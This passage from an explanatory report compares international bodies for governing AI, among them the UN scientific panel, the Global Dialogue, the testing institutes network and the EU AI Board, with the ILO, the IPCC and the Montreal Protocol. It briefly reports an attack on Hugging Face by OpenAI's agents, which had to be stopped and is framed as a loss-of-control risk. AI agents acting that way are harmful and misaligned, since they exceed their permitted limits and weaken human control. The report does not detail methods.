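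Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from people who wanted it to fail. The most serious criticism is that the panel relied heavily on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had the same problem in its letter to the prime minister, despite having far better access to models.

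In September the panel showed that it can work quickly by publishing a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief came out about two months after the attack, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping the agents that time did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable systems. Briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, but a full report in 2027 would have been too late for the gathering. United Nations University (2025) had likewise concluded that technologies such as AI need faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide.

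As of December 2026, the panel is due to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews its agreement on digital policy at the session that opens in September 2027.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member and to companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

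The Dialogue cannot make rules. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Safety is one of seven subjects the resolution lists, which also include human rights and open-source software. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' first summary described "emerging convergence" on points few governments would dispute, such as protecting children and helping poorer countries build their own expertise.

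The second meeting could produce more. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The co-chairs have to hold talks between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Companies and charities can contribute, but the agreement will be between governments.

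### The network of testing institutes

The European Commission and nine countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) describes the network's members as technical organisations. They all belong to governments or the Commission, so the network is not a multi-stakeholder body.

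In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members, so the United States stayed in. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in testing, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

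Shared methods are useful because a developer could otherwise pass a weak test in one country and cite the result in another. But the network can't make developers submit models or make members share their results with each other. China isn't a member, though the institutes can test any Chinese model that can be downloaded.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after its AI summit in November 2023, summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it. Britain, 27 other countries and the EU launched the project. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

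Governments influence the report through an Expert Advisory Panel. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat works with the countries to form this panel, then collects its comments and coordinates the edits. The panel advises the chair, who has the final say over who writes the report, so a government can object to a sentence but can't veto it.

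A government that dislikes the report can still withhold its support, as *Time* reported the United States did with the second edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

### The European AI Board

The European AI Board helps the EU's member states and the European Commission apply the AI Act consistently. Under Article 65 of the Act, each of the 27 national governments appoints one representative for a three-year term, which can be renewed once. Only these representatives can vote, and each has one vote regardless of their country's population. One of them chairs the board.

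The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes part as an observer. The Commission's AI Office attends meetings and runs the secretariat but can't vote. The board can invite other authorities or experts to discuss matters that concern them. Companies and civil society have no seats, though they can advise the board through the separate Advisory Forum.

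The board issues opinions and recommendations on subjects from national enforcement to testing and standards. It can't fine a developer or order a model off the market, but unlike the UN panel, it advises authorities that can do both. These are the Commission for general-purpose models and national authorities for many other AI systems.

| Body | Who holds the seats | Who appoints them | Strongest power |
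|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publishing reports and briefs |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members and other participants | Each delegation or organisation | Agreeing on priorities |
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten institutes and government offices | Their governments | Agreeing on test methods |
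| AI Safety Report's advisory panel | Experts from participating countries and organisations | Those countries and organisations | Commenting on drafts |
| European AI Board | 27 national representatives | Their governments | Advising on EU law |

None of the five bodies gives companies, unions or charities a vote alongside governments. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given non-government representatives a vote for more than a century.

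### Employers and workers with votes

The ILO, founded in 1919, sets international standards for working conditions. Each of its 187 member countries can send four voting delegates to the annual conference, two from the government, one who represents employers and one who represents workers. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, if such organisations exist. Delegates vote individually, so a union leader can vote against her own government. The smaller body that runs the ILO between conferences has the same ratio, with 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers.

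The conference adopts a convention by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and the convention then binds the countries that ratify it. When everyone votes, governments hold half the votes, so even if they all vote in favour, they need a third of the other delegates. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so they can't block a convention alone, but they can if more than a sixth of the government delegates join them.

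Winning the vote may achieve little if the losing side stays opposed. In 1996 the conference adopted a convention to protect people who work at home for an employer, by 246 votes to 14, with 152 abstentions. Employers had opposed the convention, and most of them abstained. Thirty years later, fewer than 20 countries have ratified it.

After adoption, every government must put the convention before its parliament or other lawmaking authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases. This applies even to governments that voted against it. Many miss the deadline, and parliaments can reject the convention. The United States has ratified only 14 of more than 190 conventions.

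Ratification doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2020, the ILO's 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour became the first that every member had ratified. The ILO and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024, including 54 million in dangerous work. That was more than 100 million fewer than in 2000. The convention may have helped, but economic growth and free schooling probably did too. The ILO can question governments in public and publish criticism of them, but it can't fine a mine's owner or send inspectors into the mine without permission.

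### Governments that approve the science

Scientists write the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of its 195 member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists in the room. Any government can object to a sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that would contradict the underlying report.

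If each of the 195 governments had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, only about 14 percent of sentences would pass without objection, and the delegates would have to negotiate the rest.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that they had removed nearly 75 percent of his section's text. Governments also deleted figures that sorted countries' emissions by national income. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss in *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014). Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) that the choice of categories was political too, since it could affect which countries people expected to pay for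 cuts. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Berlin may not be typical. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared drafts with final versions and found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in recent reports. The summaries shrank mainly when a subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In the one summary the researchers tracked from start to finish, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to governments' written comments. Length is a crude measure, though, because a summary can grow longer even if a sentence is removed to avoid embarrassment.

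The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments find it harder to dispute findings they have approved themselves. Negotiators can then argue about what to do instead of whether the planet is warming. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written for people designing a panel on drug-resistant infections, focuses mainly on the uptake of findings and participation by poorer countries.

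But governments don't always accept a report after approving its summary. In October 2018, they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. That December, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let the UN climate talks in Poland "welcome" the report.

### What would work for AI safety

Line-by-line approval by governments would work poorly for AI safety. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and developers can release dozens of AI models in that time. Climate scientists also work mostly from public records, whereas much of the important evidence about AI is inside companies, so governments could spend a week agreeing on a sentence about a test that no outsider had been able to check.

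The objections would also come from the countries that matter most. The UN panel's September brief discussed an American company by name, and an American delegate with a veto could have demanded a vaguer text. A vaguer text might have won more support in Washington, but the United States already rejects the panel's authority and might have dismissed that version too.

Before the UN panel existed, Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall proposed a compromise in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An advisory council could change the wording of the panel's report only if two thirds of its members approved each amendment. It would seek consensus on the final report and, failing that, approve it by a two-thirds vote. No country could remove a sentence on its own, but a large bloc could. A sentence about the power of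 American and Chinese companies might therefore be more likely to survive than one about weak regulation in a hundred other countries.

If an international AI body used the ILO's voting system, each country would send one industry delegate. Nearly all of these delegates would come from companies that buy AI, because few countries have a frontier developer. OpenAI and its rivals might hold a handful of the nearly 200 industry votes, a much smaller share than companies have on many national councils. Businesses that depend on AI might well vote for strict tests of the models they buy, especially if developers had to pay for the tests.

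A large majority at the conference couldn't bind the United States or China without their consent. If every other country ratified a convention on training advanced models, the convention would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. Countries could still apply the rules to models sold to their citizens, as the EU does. They would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where an accident might happen first.

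The ILO rule most worth copying requires governments to put each standard before their national parliaments. Governments could agree to do this within six months for any safety standard the testing network adopts, and to explain publicly if they reject it. This would resemble the British government's duty to answer the Climate Change Committee. It would also keep governments' replies separate from the scientific report, so governments could disagree with the scientists without rewriting their report. The agreement would still be voluntary, and a government that expects to reject most standards might never sign it.

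### A few capable states or everyone?

A few countries host nearly all frontier developers, so those countries could deal with much of the danger. Suppose the United States and China could each require a safeguard that costs its own economy $10 billion a year. Each safeguard would prevent $40 billion of expected harm a year, of which $8 billion would fall on the United States, $8 billion on China and $24 billion on everyone else.

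Neither country would act alone, because it would pay $10 billion to save itself $8 billion. If both act, each saves $16 billion and comes out $6 billion ahead. But each would do even better if only the other acted, since it would save $8 billion and pay nothing. An agreement could therefore benefit both, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to it.

Small groups also find it easier to share secrets. A government that would show its test results to four trusted allies is unlikely to show them to 192 other countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) contrasts this deal with the UN's newer and broader processes. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that leaders of the G7, a group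 of rich democracies, had discussed sharing information about incidents earlier that summer, and that France, the host, invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to take part.

One argument for including everyone is that the rest of the world would save $48 billion if both countries acted, so other countries have a strong reason to help an agreement succeed. They could help by refusing to buy AI from a country that dropped its safeguard. If this cost that country more than $2 billion a year, each of the two countries would do better to keep its safeguard, whatever the other did.

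A shared view of the danger also matters. If the United States and China believed that the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, each would expect a joint agreement to save it $8 billion and cost it $10 billion, so neither would sign. A scientific body that both trusted could change this. The UN panel has two members from each country, but its influence on American policy looks limited while the US government opposes it. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance".

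Countries outside a small group may also learn about dangers too late. Australia belongs to the testing network, but it learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's belated email. A country with no testing institute would be even less likely to find out on its own. According to the UN panel's findings, reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For them, a universal panel may be the only source of advice that doesn't come from a developer or a powerful ally.

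Governments can use more than one kind of body. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches dangerous levels of ability. A coalition could start such an institution and let other countries join later.

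The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, grew this way. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, agreeing to limit chemicals that a small number of companies produced. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. But the United States, home to the largest producer, supported it from the start. Customs officers could also inspect a shipment of refrigerants, whereas nobody has yet agreed on a reliable way to check what another country's AI developers are training.
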